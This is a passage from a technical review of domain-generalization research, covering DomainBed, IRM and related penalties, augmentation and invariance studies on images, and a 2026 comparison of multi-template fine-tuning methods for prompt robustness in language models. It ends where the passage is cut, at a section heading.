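The DomainBed testbed has seven image datasets. One contains handwritten digits at different angles, and another contains digits whose color correlates differently with the label in each environment. The other five contain more natural variation, such as photographs, cartoons and sketches of the same kinds of object.

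In each run they hid one environment, trained on the others and measured accuracy on the hidden one. Every method got 20 random settings of its hyperparameters, the values that a developer fixes before training, such as the learning rate and the penalty weight λ. They ran the whole study three times with new random choices, which took 45,900 networks. To choose among the settings, they compared three rules:

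- **Training-domain validation:** choose the model that is most accurate on held-back examples from the training environments.
- **Leave-one-domain-out:** hold out each training environment in turn, choose the setting with the best average accuracy on the held-out ones, and retrain on all of them.
- **Test-domain validation:** choose the model that is most accurate on examples from the test environment. A real developer could not do this, so the result only indicates what better selection might achieve.

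The table gives the average accuracy over the seven datasets, in percent. CORAL and MMD are simpler relatives of DANN that match feature distributions without a domain classifier.

| Method | Training-domain validation | Leave-one-domain-out | Test-domain validation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 67.0 | 63.8 | 68.9 |
| IRM | 66.0 | 62.9 | 69.2 |
| DANN | 66.4 | 61.2 | 68.2 |
| DANN within each label | 66.1 | 61.1 | 68.7 |
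| CORAL | 67.2 | 63.9 | 69.1 |
| MMD | 66.8 | 64.7 | 69.4 |

No method beat ordinary training by more than a point under any of the model-selection rules. Matching features within each label, which avoids the lower bounds for label shift, did no better than plain DANN under training-domain validation. IRM averaged one point below ordinary training under that rule, mostly because of one dataset, DomainNet, where it scored 35.7% and ordinary training scored 41.2%.

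Ordinary training also beat the best published results on four of the datasets. On PACS, which contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, it scored 85.7% against 84.5%. That comparison is less informative because Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz used a larger network than most earlier work, strong augmentation and careful tuning. They acknowledge that other methods might benefit from the same improvements. But in their own runs, every method had these advantages and none did clearly better than the rest.

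"Ordinary training" here includes random crops, flips and color changes on every dataset except the two datasets of digits. The equivalent for prompts is therefore fine-tuning on multiple templates.

### How tuning decided earlier claims

The colored digits show why the selection rule matters. As in the earlier experiments, shape matches the label 75% of the time. Color matches it 90% of the time in one environment, 80% in another and 10% in the third.

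Suppose the third environment is the test environment. On validation data from the other two, a model that relies on color is right 85% of the time and the best shape model is right 75% of the time, so the developer picks the color model. It is right only 10% of the time in the test environment. With validation data from the test environment, the developer would have picked the shape model.

With training-domain validation, IRM averaged 51.8% over the three possible test environments and ordinary training averaged 52.0%. With test-domain validation, IRM averaged 70.2% and ordinary training 58.5%. A researcher who tuned IRM on the test environment and ordinary training on the training environments could report a gain of 18 points. Tuning both on the test environment would reduce the gain to 12 points, and tuning both on the training environments would eliminate it. The colored digits also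 account for IRM's small overall lead under test-domain validation. Without them, IRM averages about 69% and ordinary training about 71%.

Some earlier papers did not state how their authors chose hyperparameters, so they may have used test data to choose them. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz therefore consider a method incomplete until its designers specify a selection rule.

Tuning can also hide the harm done by stronger penalties, because a penalty method with λ close to zero is almost the same as ordinary training, and a search that favors small values of λ will therefore produce nearly equal scores.

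### Hospital records, reviews and code

In *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings*, Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues (2021) examined this possibility by varying λ. They used records of 30,680 intensive-care patients to predict deaths in hospital from the first 48 hours of care. The environments were regions of the United States, with the South as the test region. They measured AUROC, the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to one who survived, which is 0.5 for guessing.

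Ordinary training on the other regions reached 0.879 in the South, compared with 0.852 for a model trained on the South's own data, so the South was not really a different environment for this task. Performance in the South fell as Zhang and colleagues increased λ, and the best results came from settings equivalent to ordinary training. This was probably because the penalties discouraged features that varied somewhat between the training regions but were still useful in the South.

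Their chest X-rays did involve a real change, because the test hospital was outside the United States. Ordinary training scored 0.862 there, compared with 0.894 for a model trained on that hospital's own images. None of the seven alternatives improved on ordinary training across eight diagnoses, and two of them scored about 0.80. On pneumonia alone, CORAL scored 0.756 and ordinary training 0.718, but this difference is smaller than the standard deviation of the ordinary score, which was 0.053.

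WILDS, a benchmark by Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, extends the comparison to text and code. One dataset contains Amazon reviews, with reviewers as the environments, and is scored by accuracy for the reviewer at the tenth percentile. Another contains Python code from different repositories, and the score is accuracy in predicting the names of methods and classes. Sener and Koltun (2023), in *Domain Generalization without Excess Empirical Risk*, report these scores in new environments:

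| Method | Amazon reviews | Python code |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 53.8 | 67.9 |
| CORAL | 52.9 | 65.9 |
| CORAL with their reformulation | 53.7 | 68.3 |

The differences on reviews are within about one standard deviation, but on code CORAL is clearly worse than ordinary training. Neither dataset tests a change of prompt, but the results show that the pattern in DomainBed extends beyond images.

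### Does the penalty spoil the ordinary loss?

The reformulation in the table responds to these disappointing results. Error in a new environment equals error in the training environments plus the gap between the two. A penalty that narrows the gap can still increase error in the new environment if it raises training error by more than it reduces the gap.

The Python scores fit this explanation. In familiar repositories, ordinary training scored 75.4% and CORAL 70.6%. In new repositories, CORAL lost 4.7 points and ordinary training lost 7.5, but CORAL still scored lower because it had started so far behind. Sener and Koltun report that CORAL had the smaller gap on seven of nine WILDS problems, while ordinary training had the better score in new environments on seven of the nine.

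They propose to minimize the penalty only among models that already minimize the ordinary loss:

minimize Penalty(θ) over θ, subject to: θ minimizes L(θ).

Here θ stands for the model's weights and L for the ordinary loss. Large networks usually have many settings of the weights with equally low loss, so the penalty can still favor some of these settings over others. In practice, the method limits how far each update may depart from the ordinary gradient, and the limit shrinks as 1/√t over training. To keep the computation manageable, it only keeps or reverses the sign of each weight's gradient and leaves its size unchanged.

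Sener and Koltun's reformulation improved CORAL on all seven WILDS datasets they tested. They claim it also beat ordinary training on six, but their results show five, because its score on reviews was 0.1 points lower. On images of tumors it reached 75.2%, compared with 70.3% for ordinary training, with standard deviations of 4.4 and 6.4. The gain on code was only 0.4 points but larger than the variation between runs. On DomainBed, three reformulated methods averaged 67.7% to 68.2%, compared with 66.6% for ordinary training in the same set of results.

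This is reasonable evidence that excess training loss explains part of the earlier failure. The remedy is slow, however, because it requires a separate gradient for each environment. One pass through the Python data took 420 minutes instead of 186, although Sener and Koltun compensated by training for fewer passes.

The reformulation also can't help when low training loss depends on a misleading feature. On the colored digits, a model that ignores color has a higher training loss, which the constraint rules out. The reformulated methods scored about 52% there, roughly the same as ordinary training. Crossed templates should not create this conflict, since one model can give the correct answer under all of them. That makes the reformulation a better fit for prompts than for colored digits, though this is an inference.

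### Do the benchmarks contain too little spurious correlation?

Defenders of IRM can also object that most of DomainBed tests the wrong problem. IRM addresses correlation shift, in which the relationship between a misleading feature, such as color, and the label changes, rather than diversity shift, in which the style of the inputs changes, as from photographs to sketches. The colored digits are the only DomainBed dataset designed to contain correlation shift.

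*Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2022) tested 14 existing methods on five datasets with correlation shift. With training-domain validation, no method exceeded 28% accuracy in the hardest environment of any dataset. On one dataset, where the task was to detect beards in photographs of celebrities and hats were the misleading feature, ordinary training scored 16.8% and IRM scored 20.4%. Adding spurious correlation to the benchmark was therefore not enough to make the methods succeed.

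Li, Wu and colleagues then changed the validation data. They trained a network to extract features that, together with the label, reveal the environment. For the digits, the main such feature is color. They paired each validation example with the differently labeled example whose features were most similar. A red digit labeled 1 might be paired with a red digit labeled 0, so that color no longer predicted the label. They could build the training batches the same way, without using the test environment.

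The table shows accuracy on colored digits in the hardest environment, where the highest possible score is 75%.

| Method | Original data | Balanced validation | Balanced validation and training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 10.0 | 30.7 | 69.7 |
| IRM | 10.2 | 40.1 | 67.6 |
| DANN within each label | 10.2 | 45.9 | 66.4 |
| CORAL | 9.9 | 33.2 | 68.0 |

When only the validation data were balanced, DANN applied within each label and IRM both did better than ordinary training, which supports the defenders. When the training data were balanced too, ordinary training did at least as well as the others. The beard task was less decisive. With both kinds of balancing, IRM scored 65.7% in the hardest environment and ordinary training scored 61.0%, but ordinary training's score had a standard deviation of 4.9.

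Crossed templates provide this balance by design, so these results fit the earlier argument that an IRM penalty has little to add to them.

Zhang and colleagues also added an artificial correlation to their hospital data. They gave the model a copy of the correct answer, but made it wrong for 0%, 10% and 20% of patients in the three training regions and for 90% in the test region. Ordinary training scored an AUROC of 0.305, and the best alternative scored 0.400. A model without the misleading copy would have scored about 0.88. When they chose hyperparameters on a separate group of patients for whom the copy was uninformative, ordinary training rose to 0.678 and IRM to 0.733. Changing the validation data thus made much more difference than changing the training method.

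Papers on newer versions of IRM report larger gains. *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* (Yoshida and Slavakis, 2025) proves that the squared gradient in IRMv1's penalty is at most the training loss times a constant that depends on the features. A large network that fits its training data almost perfectly can therefore have a negligible penalty even if it uses misleading features. A language model fine-tuned to a very low loss could have the same problem.

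One method squares each example's gradient before averaging, so that positive and negative gradients can't cancel. A version that also penalizes differences in this average between environments scored 68.1% on colored digits, compared with 64.7% for IRMv1 and 30.9% for ordinary training. Across four datasets, it averaged 69.3%, compared with 48.4% for ordinary training.

Almost all of that lead comes from the colored digits and colored clothing datasets, for which Yoshida and Slavakis selected models on the test environment. On the two datasets with changes of style, they used training-domain validation, and the new version scored 75.9% and 58.4%, compared with 76.7% and 57.7% for ordinary training. They also set λ to 1,000,000 for the colored datasets and to 1 for the others, which requires knowing in advance what kind of shift to expect. The work shows that IRMv1's penalty can be improved,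 but it doesn't overturn DomainBed's result for developers who can't tune on the test environment.

### Recent domain-adversarial work on text and image-text models

*Learning Beyond Domains* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares several text classification methods, most of them on RoBERTa, a 2019 model. The table gives their macro-F1 scores, which average performance over the labels, for classifying sentiment in product reviews, rumors in posts about news events, and logical relations between sentences from different genres. PDA and EAGLE are adversarial methods.

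| Method | Sentiment | Rumors | Sentence relations |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDA | 91.65 | 40.77 | 27.00 |
| EAGLE | 91.78 | 74.83 | 80.55 |
| Their own method | 92.04 | 78.18 | 81.74 |

Li, Wang and colleagues attribute PDA's collapse to the instability of adversarial training. On one news event, PDA and another failed method both scored 43.81 in every run, which suggests that both gave every post the same label. But EAGLE did not collapse, and all the baselines kept the hyperparameters from their original papers, so poor tuning for the new datasets could also explain the failure. IRM also scored low, but it was tested on a simpler network than RoBERTa, so its scores are weak evidence about IRM itself.

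Their own method replaces the adversary with a second fill-in-the-blank question about which domain a text came from. During training, the target answer is always a randomly chosen wrong domain. They intend this to make the model ignore the domain, but the loss rewards the model for recognizing it. With three domains, a model that ignores the domain and gives each one a probability of 1/3 has a loss of log 3, or 1.10. A model that recognizes the true domain can rule it out and split the probability evenly between the other two, which lowers the loss to log 2, or 0.69.

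The method also adds a contrastive loss that pulls texts with the same label together. With both additions removed, the method is close to ordinary training, and it averaged 91.46 on sentiment, 0.58 points below the full method. Using only one of the additions gave about the same average as using neither. The experiment did not include this comparison for rumors or sentence relations, where the reported advantages over other methods are larger.

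For image-text models, Khoee and colleagues compared their gradient-reversal method with CoOp, which learns the same kind of prompt vectors without an adversary. On a dataset with four image styles, their method reached 84.5% accuracy, compared with 82.27% for CoOp. The best versions reserve half of the vectors for the domain loss and half for the class loss. When both losses shared all the vectors, accuracy was 83.5%, and on PACS this version sometimes scored below CoOp. The gain is promising, but CoOp was the only baseline. An experiment that split the vectors without reversing the gradient could show how much of the gain comes from the adversary.

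### Large pretrained models

DomainBed's scores from 2020 and the clinical scores from 2021 are now out of date as measures of what models can do. Pretraining on much larger datasets has since changed the results on style far more than any penalty did. Li, Wu and colleagues froze two large pretrained image models, CLIP and EVA, and trained only a linear classifier on their features. They compared the two models with ResNet-50, the network used in most of DomainBed.

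| Model and test | PACS | Office-Home | Colored digits | Beards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, familiar environments | 96.3 | 80.4 | 86.6 | 83.6 |
| ResNet-50, new environments | 85.5 | 66.5 | 51.5 | 52.0 |
| CLIP (large transformer), new environments | 98.4 | 88.3 | 52.5 | 53.8 |
| EVA, new environments | 98.7 | 90.7 | 51.3 | 53.6 |

On PACS and Office-Home, which involve changes of style, the large models did better in new environments than ResNet-50 did in familiar ones. Their pretraining data probably included many sketches and cartoons, so these styles were new only to the linear classifier. Pretraining on image-text pairs did not guarantee high accuracy, since a version of CLIP built on ResNet-50 scored only 64.1% on PACS. On the two datasets with correlation shift, scale barely helped.

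These models date from 2021 and 2022, and there appears to be no comparison on DomainBed's scale that uses current models and tunes all methods equally. The available evidence favors ordinary training on a strong pretrained model when only style changes. When a misleading feature predicts the label, pretraining is not enough, and balancing the data is the best-supported approach.

### Predictions for prompts

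These benchmarks suggest that well-tuned ordinary training on varied prompts should match most special objectives. This is because crossed templates, where each example appears under every template, resemble a change of style more than a correlation shift, and because pretraining already exposes a language model to many ways of asking a question. The benchmarks also suggest that special objectives should have more room to help when wording is correlated with the answer, as it may be in user logs. Even then, a developer should first try to remove the correlation by crossing the templates.

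A language model's accuracy on the prompt templates used in tuning probably overstates its accuracy on new templates. In image classification, ResNet-50's accuracy was 10.8 points lower on PACS and 13.9 points lower on Office-Home when it was tested on new styles instead of familiar ones. A developer who reports accuracy on new questions under old templates would miss a comparable loss. Familiar templates might still be adequate for choosing between models, since validation on the training domains selected better models in DomainBed than leave-one-domain-out validation did.

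A fair test could use eight templates for training, two for choosing hyperparameters and two for the final score, and give each method the same number of trials and the same computing budget. The final two templates should differ from the others in more than punctuation, for example in the type of question. Setting templates aside is practical because a developer can write a new one much more easily than find a new hospital. If a consistency loss still beat ordinary training by several points across many such divisions, that would be evidence against the prediction that the two should match.

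## Image experiments on invariance to chosen transformations

In data augmentation, the designer chooses how to change an image, such as by adding noise or cropping it more tightly, whereas DomainBed researchers worked with existing environments. This choice makes augmentation the closest image counterpart to rewording a prompt. None of the experiments below involved prompts, so all the predictions about rewording are inferences.

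### Training on one distortion and testing on another

In *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018) trained ResNet-50 networks from scratch to sort photographs into 16 everyday categories, such as dog, car and chair. Each network in the first group was trained on only one kind of image, such as blurred, rotated or noisy photographs. These networks classified their own kind of image more accurately than human observers, who saw each picture for 200 milliseconds. Compared with training on ordinary color photographs, this training slightly improved accuracy on a few other distortions and reduced it on others.

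The clearest failure involved two kinds of noise that look much alike to people. Uniform noise adds a random amount to every pixel, and salt-and-pepper noise turns random pixels black or white. A network trained on either one performed close to chance on the other.

Training on more kinds of distortion did not make networks robust to a kind of noise left out of training. Geirhos and colleagues trained two further networks, each on every distortion except one of the two kinds of noise. Each network reached high accuracy on all eight distortions in its training data, but only 11 to 14% on the omitted noise. Chance was about 6%, and a network trained on that noise scored above 70%.

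The image experiment suggests that fine-tuning a language model under one prompt template will mainly help with that template, even if another looks almost the same to a reader. The failure to carry over to other templates should be milder than in the image experiment, because those networks started from random weights with no earlier exposure to noise. A language model has already been trained on text in many layouts, so the closest parallel is a layout that is rare in its pretraining data.

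### Similarity between training and test changes

Some augmentations help with changes that were absent from training. In *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) found that geometric augmentations such as shifts reduced errors on motion-blurred images, although no training image was blurred. Color augmentations did not reduce these errors. The training method overlaid several altered copies of each image, and overlaid shifted copies look like a blur.

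To measure this resemblance, Mintun and colleagues used a network's last hidden layer, Φ. They described a transformation t by its average effect on the features,

f(t) = E[Φ(t(x)) − Φ(x)],

and defined the distance from a set of augmentations A to a corruption c as

d(A, c) = min over a in A of ‖f(a) − f̄(c)‖,

where f̄(c) is the average of f over random instances of the corruption. They then trained a network on small photographs with each of the 512 possible subsets of nine basic transformations. For 12 of 15 corruptions, the rank correlation between this distance and the network's error was above 0.6. Brightness was one of the exceptions.

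The formula uses the nearest augmentation because a small share of similar examples can be enough. When Mintun and colleagues trained on a mixture of motion blur and impulse noise, the error on impulse noise stayed low until its share of the mixture was almost zero.

If similarity explains the gains, the gains should be smaller on unfamiliar corruptions. The usual benchmark, ImageNet-C, applies 15 corruptions to photographs from ImageNet, a dataset with 1,000 classes. Mintun and colleagues created 30 new corruptions and kept the ten least similar to those in ImageNet-C. They adjusted the severity so that a network with default augmentation made about the same number of errors on both sets. The table gives the error rates in percent.

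| Augmentation | What it adds | ImageNet-C | Dissimilar corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | Nothing further | 58.1 | 57.7 |
| AutoAugment | Combinations tuned for accuracy on clean images | 55.0 | 55.7 |
| Stylized-ImageNet | Artistic styles | 52.4 | 55.8 |
| Patch Gaussian | Noise in square patches | 49.3 | 56.6 |
| ANT | Noise from a trained generator | 48.8 | 53.9 |
| AugMix | Blends of common transformations | 49.2 | 52.4 |
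| DeepAugment | Distortions from a disturbed image network | 46.6 | 51.0 |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | Both | 41.0 | 48.3 |

Every special augmentation still beat the default, but by a smaller margin. Patch Gaussian's advantage fell from 8.8 points to 1.1, and AugMix's from 8.9 to 5.3. Five other robust models, which did not rely mainly on augmentation, showed no consistent rise in error, so the new corruptions were probably not harder in general. But the averages depend heavily on the choice of corruptions. Without two of the ten, AutoAugment and Patch Gaussian would have performed almost the same as the default.

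A developer could apply the same formula to prompts, with Φ as a language model's internal state and t as a change of template. The formula would then predict that training helps more with a new template the closer it is to one of the training templates. This differs from the earlier linear argument in one testable case, where one training template changes only the separators, another changes only the capitalization, and a test template changes both. The test template lies within the directions covered by training, so the linear argument predicts full stability. But it may still be far from each training template, in which case the nearest-template distance predicts some remaining sensitivity.

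### Why some augmentations helped more widely

*AugMix* (2019) applies several random chains of simple transformations to an image and blends the results. A single long chain can make the image unrecognizable, and blending reduces this risk while keeping the variety. The randomness also helps because networks tend to memorize a fixed set of augmentations. AugMix adds a consistency loss based on the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which makes it the image method most similar to PPCL.

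*The Many Faces of Robustness* (2020) introduced DeepAugment, which distorts a photograph by passing it through an image-to-image network and altering the network's internal calculations. The distorted images vary far more than rotated copies do, but the object stays recognizable. Training uses both clean and distorted images.

The combination of DeepAugment and AugMix reduced error by 17.1 points on ImageNet-C and by 9.4 on the dissimilar corruptions, so more than half of its advantage remained. Mintun and colleagues attribute this to the breadth of the augmentations, which makes them more likely to include something close to an unfamiliar corruption. They also found that adding many dissimilar augmentations raised error much less than adding a few similar ones lowered it. Variety therefore does little harm, but it doesn't guarantee similar gains on every corruption. The combination reduced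 error on one kind of periodic noise from 79.0% to 48.0%, but on a corruption called inverse sparkles only from 76.7% to 74.3%.

Some of these gains extend to real photographs. *Towards Robustness of Neural Networks* (2021) reports that every intervention that helped on ImageNet-C also helped on 1,000 blurry pictures from Flickr, where DeepAugment with AugMix had the lowest error. Diverse augmentation also helped with artistic renditions of objects, but not on a dataset of clothing or one of shop fronts. Mintun and colleagues suggest that similarity could explain why synthetic corruptions predict performance on some real changes but not others.

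*Suppress and Diversify* (2026) still describes augmentation as a dominant approach that consistently improves robustness to corruption. This fits the earlier results, because even the narrow augmentations improved average performance on dissimilar corruptions.

For prompts, different kinds of templates should therefore help more than the same number of small variations on one layout. Mintun and colleagues' comparison is evidence for varied augmentations but not for consistency losses, because it does not separate the effect of AugMix's loss from that of its augmentations.

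### Losses that average accuracy hides

Random cropping is a standard augmentation for image classifiers. In *The Effects of Regularization and Data Augmentation are Class Dependent*, Balestriero, Bottou and LeCun (2022) trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet and varied the smallest fraction of a photograph that a crop could keep, from 100% down to 8%. Stronger cropping raised average accuracy, but accuracy fell from 68% to 46% on the class "barn spider" and from 62% to 40% on "academic gown".

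Losses this large were not typical. A statistical test at 95% confidence identified 4.5% of the classes as not benefiting from cropping. The share was 1.0% for a small vision transformer and 0.1% for ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional network. Weight decay, which penalizes large weights and doesn't alter the images, also affected classes unevenly, so the problem is not specific to augmentation.

The effect carried over to a new task. Balestriero and colleagues froze the trained network and fitted a new classifier on top of it to recognize about 10,000 classes of plants and animals. Cropping during the original training reduced accuracy on one of these classes from 70% to 30%.

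They attribute the losses partly to labels that no longer fit the cropped image. Networks could recognize some classes from 8% of a photograph, but accuracy on others began to fall once a crop kept only about half. The losses remained even when they stopped cropping the affected classes.

*Understanding the Detrimental Class-level Effects of Data Augmentation* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2024) shows that the original labels exaggerated the damage. Many ImageNet photographs fit more than one class but carry only one label. With annotations that accept every suitable label, the 50 worst-affected classes lost about 1 point on average instead of 5. Some of this reduction was expected, because Kirichenko and colleagues chose the 50 classes because of their losses under the original labels. The number of classes that lost more than 4 points also fell, from 83 to 37, although another passage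 in the paper implies that it fell only to about 50. For "barn spider", the strongest cropping gave the best accuracy under the new annotations.

A tight crop of a car may show only a wheel but keep the label "car". The network then learns to label wheels as cars, and accuracy on the class "wheel" falls. Leaving photographs of wheels uncropped did not fix this, because the misleading examples come from the photographs of cars.

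Kirichenko and colleagues therefore adjusted the cropping for the 50 classes that gained the most false positives, meaning images wrongly assigned to them. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Cropping | All classes | The 50 worst-affected classes |
|---|---|---|
| Strong for every class | 76.79 | 53.93 |
| Mild for every class | 74.65 | 59.11 |
| None for classes that lose accuracy | 76.11 | 43.02 |
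| Adjusted for classes that gain false positives | 76.68 | 56.34 |

The adjustment recovers a little under half of what mild cropping would recover for the affected classes, with almost no drop in the average. *Understanding and Reducing the Class-Dependent Effects of Data Augmentation* (2024) reports that treating training as a two-player game also reduced such effects across five datasets.

A rewording that preserves the meaning should not cause this problem, but one that loses information could. Suppose a program shortens the positive review "The plot drags, but I would gladly watch it again" to "The plot drags" and keeps the label. The model learns to treat a complaint as praise, so the errors appear on negative reviews. A developer who saw accuracy fall on negative reviews might stop shortening those instead of correcting the shortened positive reviews, which cause the errors.

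### Information that another task needs

An edit that is harmless in one task can change the answer in another. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2020) measured this in *What Should Not Be Contrastive in Contrastive Learning* using MoCo, a contrastive method that learns from unlabeled images. They trained it on about 125,000 photographs from 100 ImageNet classes, froze the features and fitted two linear classifiers. One identified the object, and the other identified how far the image had been rotated (0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees).

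Adding random rotation to the contrastive training reduced accuracy on the second task from 61.1% to 43.3%, where chance is 25%. The loss encourages this drop because it pulls together the features of an image and its rotated copy. Accuracy on objects also fell slightly, from 81.0% to 79.4%.

Their alternative creates several sets of features on top of a shared network. One set is invariant to all the augmentations, and each of the others stays sensitive to one of them. In the rotation-sensitive set, the loss pulls together copies of a photograph if they have the same rotation and pushes them apart if they don't, so the shared network must keep information about rotation. This method reached 65.2% accuracy on rotation and 80.2% on objects.

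Color gave a similar but less conclusive result. A classifier that used only the fully invariant features correctly identified 38.5% of images in a 1,010-species test. Adding the color-sensitive features raised this to 42.9%. The rotation-sensitive and texture-sensitive features produced similar gains, so part of each gain may come from the larger number of features.

Letter case is a possible parallel in text. "I loved this film about Paris" and "I loved this film about paris" are both positive, so a sentiment model can safely ignore the difference. But only the second contains a capitalization error, and training that makes the two representations equal in every context would remove the information needed to detect it.

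A language model has an advantage over the image network here because its prompt specifies the task. It could ignore letter case when classifying sentiment and use it when checking spelling. A consistency loss on the answers to sentiment prompts allows this but does nothing to preserve performance on proofreading. The loss should be more likely to harm proofreading if it acts on an internal state that both tasks use.

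A developer could test this by training for invariance to letter case on sentiment prompts only, and measuring proofreading accuracy before and after. If accuracy fell, the developer could add proofreading examples whose correct answers depend on letter case. Letter case can matter even in sentiment tasks. "I LOVED it" and "I loved it" are both positive, but a person might give them different star ratings.

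### Changes that alter the correct answer

A designer can also ask for invariance to every sufficiently small change instead of listing particular transformations, but some small changes alter the correct answer. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, turned a handwritten 3 into a 5 by changing 20 pixels, and a model that still answers "3" is excessively invariant. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, had already found that they could change the class-specific content of almost any image without changing a network's hidden activations.

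Tramèr and colleagues tested a digit classifier that was mathematically guaranteed, for 87% of the test images, to keep predicting the original label if no pixel changed by more than 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. Their automated attack searched for the most similar image of a different digit, allowing small shifts and rotations, and changed the original to look more like it within that limit. They also altered some images by hand.

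They then asked people to label the resulting images. The automated method changed the label in 37% of cases, and the manual method did so in 88%. The classifier agreed with people on 60% of the automated images and 12% of the manual ones, close to the shares whose label had not changed. The guarantee was mathematically valid, but on the images whose label had changed, it held the classifier to an answer that was no longer correct.

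Models that were more robust to small changes disagreed with people more often on such images. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) likewise reports that classifiers trained for this kind of robustness were more vulnerable to label-changing edits than classifiers without it.

To avoid the conflict, a distance measure would have to place every image closer to all images with the same label than to any image with a different label. Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding such a measure is as hard as solving the classification task.

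Counting changed words has the same weakness for prompts. "The film is good" and "The film is not good" differ by one word but have opposite labels, while two equivalent templates may share almost no wording apart from the review. Choosing training pairs by how few characters differ could therefore produce the faulty pairs described earlier, which teach a model to ignore differences in meaning. Measuring the spread between equivalent templates would not reveal this problem, and the spread might even narrow.

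Detecting excessive invariance requires a second test set, in which small edits change the correct answer. Tramèr and colleagues argue that data augmentation may reduce both excessive sensitivity and excessive invariance. For prompts, a developer could train on equivalent rewordings with the same answer, and on small edits that change the meaning, labeled with the new answer.

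## Controlled comparisons of training methods for prompt robustness

The image benchmarks suggested that well-tuned ordinary training on varied prompts should do about as well as training with a special objective. Sadrieh and Štefánik tested this on language models in September 2026. They compared PPCL, CoIN and four ways of arranging templates in batches, using the same models, tests and collection of training data.

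### Design of the main comparison

The four models were Qwen3-0.6B, Qwen3-8B, Llama3.2-1B and Llama3.1-8B, where the number before "B" is the size in billions of parameters. All were base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions. Fine-tuning updated all the weights of the two small models but used LoRA on the two 8B models.

The training data came from 48 datasets, with up to 10,240 examples from each, for tasks such as question answering, summarization and sentiment. The 11 test datasets used new templates and covered tasks that were absent from training: deciding whether one sentence follows from another, telling apart the senses of a word, working out what a pronoun refers to, and choosing a sensible continuation. The templates came from PromptSource, a human-written collection, with 5 to 15 for each test dataset. They differ in wording, framing and the order of the answer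 options, so they vary much more than a set of separators does.

The main score is Rouge-L, which runs from 0 to 1 and is based on the longest sequence of words that an answer shares with the reference answer. In its usual form, the reply "The review is positive" scores 0.4 if the reference is "positive", so the score depends on an answer's wording as well as its content. For each dataset, Sadrieh and Štefánik recorded the average, best and worst scores across all templates, then averaged each of these over the datasets. A "point" below means 0.01.

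Sadrieh and Štefánik tried six learning rates for each model, separately for the ordinary loss, PPCL and CoIN. According to Sadrieh's thesis, they chose the rate for all the ordinary-loss schedules using single-template training, so the multi-template schedules, unlike PPCL and CoIN, had no learning-rate search of their own. They tuned PPCL's loss weight on only the two small models and took CoIN's settings from its original paper.

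### Results

Each cell gives the average over templates, followed by the worst-template score.

| Training | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-8B | Llama3.2-1B | Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single template | 0.514 / 0.308 | 0.634 / 0.416 | 0.479 / 0.210 | 0.639 / 0.519 |
| All shuffled | 0.554 / 0.406 | 0.668 / 0.485 | 0.531 / 0.310 | 0.642 / 0.458 |
| All shuffled, label-consistent templates only | 0.549 / 0.416 | 0.663 / 0.477 | 0.531 / 0.311 | 0.634 / 0.473 |
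| One at a time | 0.563 / 0.449 | 0.653 / 0.462 | 0.534 / 0.363 | 0.645 / 0.493 |
| All in one batch | 0.556 / 0.452 | 0.655 / 0.467 | 0.524 / 0.379 | 0.648 / 0.464 |
| PPCL | 0.521 / 0.368 | 0.659 / 0.480 | 0.531 / 0.316 | 0.649 / 0.470 |
| CoIN | 0.529 / 0.392 | 0.673 / 0.480 | 0.511 / 0.302 | 0.643 / 0.530 |

On three of the four models, every method that used several templates beat single-template training on both measures. The largest gains were in the worst-template scores of the small models. Training with one template per batch raised the worst-template score from 0.210 to 0.363 on Llama3.2-1B and from 0.308 to 0.449 on Qwen3-0.6B.

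Sadrieh and Štefánik conclude that the one-at-a-time schedule gives the most reliable worst-case gains. They say that putting all templates in one batch narrows the spread mainly by lowering the best-template score. But on both small models, putting all templates in one batch also gives a slightly higher worst-template score than one at a time, so the evidence for preferring either schedule is thin.

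Multi-template training also takes more update steps, because each example appears several times. To check whether the extra steps explained the gains, Sadrieh and Štefánik trained the small models on a single template for five passes through the data instead of one. The worst-template score rose to 0.242 on Llama3.2-1B and 0.354 on Qwen3-0.6B. Extra steps therefore account for about a fifth of the gain from one-at-a-time training on Llama3.2-1B and a third on Qwen3-0.6B.

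Because PPCL and CoIN need label-consistent templates, the fairest baseline for them is training on the same restricted data without a special loss (third row of the table). Compared with that baseline, CoIN's average is 2 points lower on both small models and about 1 point higher on both 8B models. PPCL's average is 2.8 points lower on Qwen3-0.6B, 1.5 points higher on Llama3.1-8B and about the same on the other two. The special losses may help larger models more, but two models of each size are too few to establish this.

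Sadrieh and Štefánik report only one case in which a special loss had the highest average: CoIN on Qwen3-8B, which beat plain shuffling by half a point. Llama3.1-8B was also an exception, in that almost every multi-template method lowered its worst-template score, some significantly. Sadrieh and Štefánik suggest that this model had little left to gain, because it did well with a single template and improved mainly in the first 1,000 steps.

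A second exception is under rank accuracy, which measures only whether the model gives the correct option a higher probability than the other options. By this measure, PPCL was the best method on Llama3.1-8B, with an average of 58.7% and a worst-template score of 48.7%, compared with 56.4% and 45.6% for plain shuffling. On Qwen3-8B, all the methods averaged about 50%, within 0.3 points of each other. Sadrieh attributes such small differences to a ceiling, but 50% is far from any ceiling on accuracy.

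Putting solved examples in the prompt requires no training. With four examples, the untrained Qwen3-8B averaged 0.660, with a worst-template score of 0.469, close to the results of fine-tuning. The same approach averaged only 0.192, with a worst-template score of 0.056, on Llama3.2-1B, whose base version mostly failed to follow the required format. The comparison favored this approach because the examples came from the test datasets and included the correct answers. The examples also make every request longer, whereas fine-tuning is done only once.

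### How stable the rankings are

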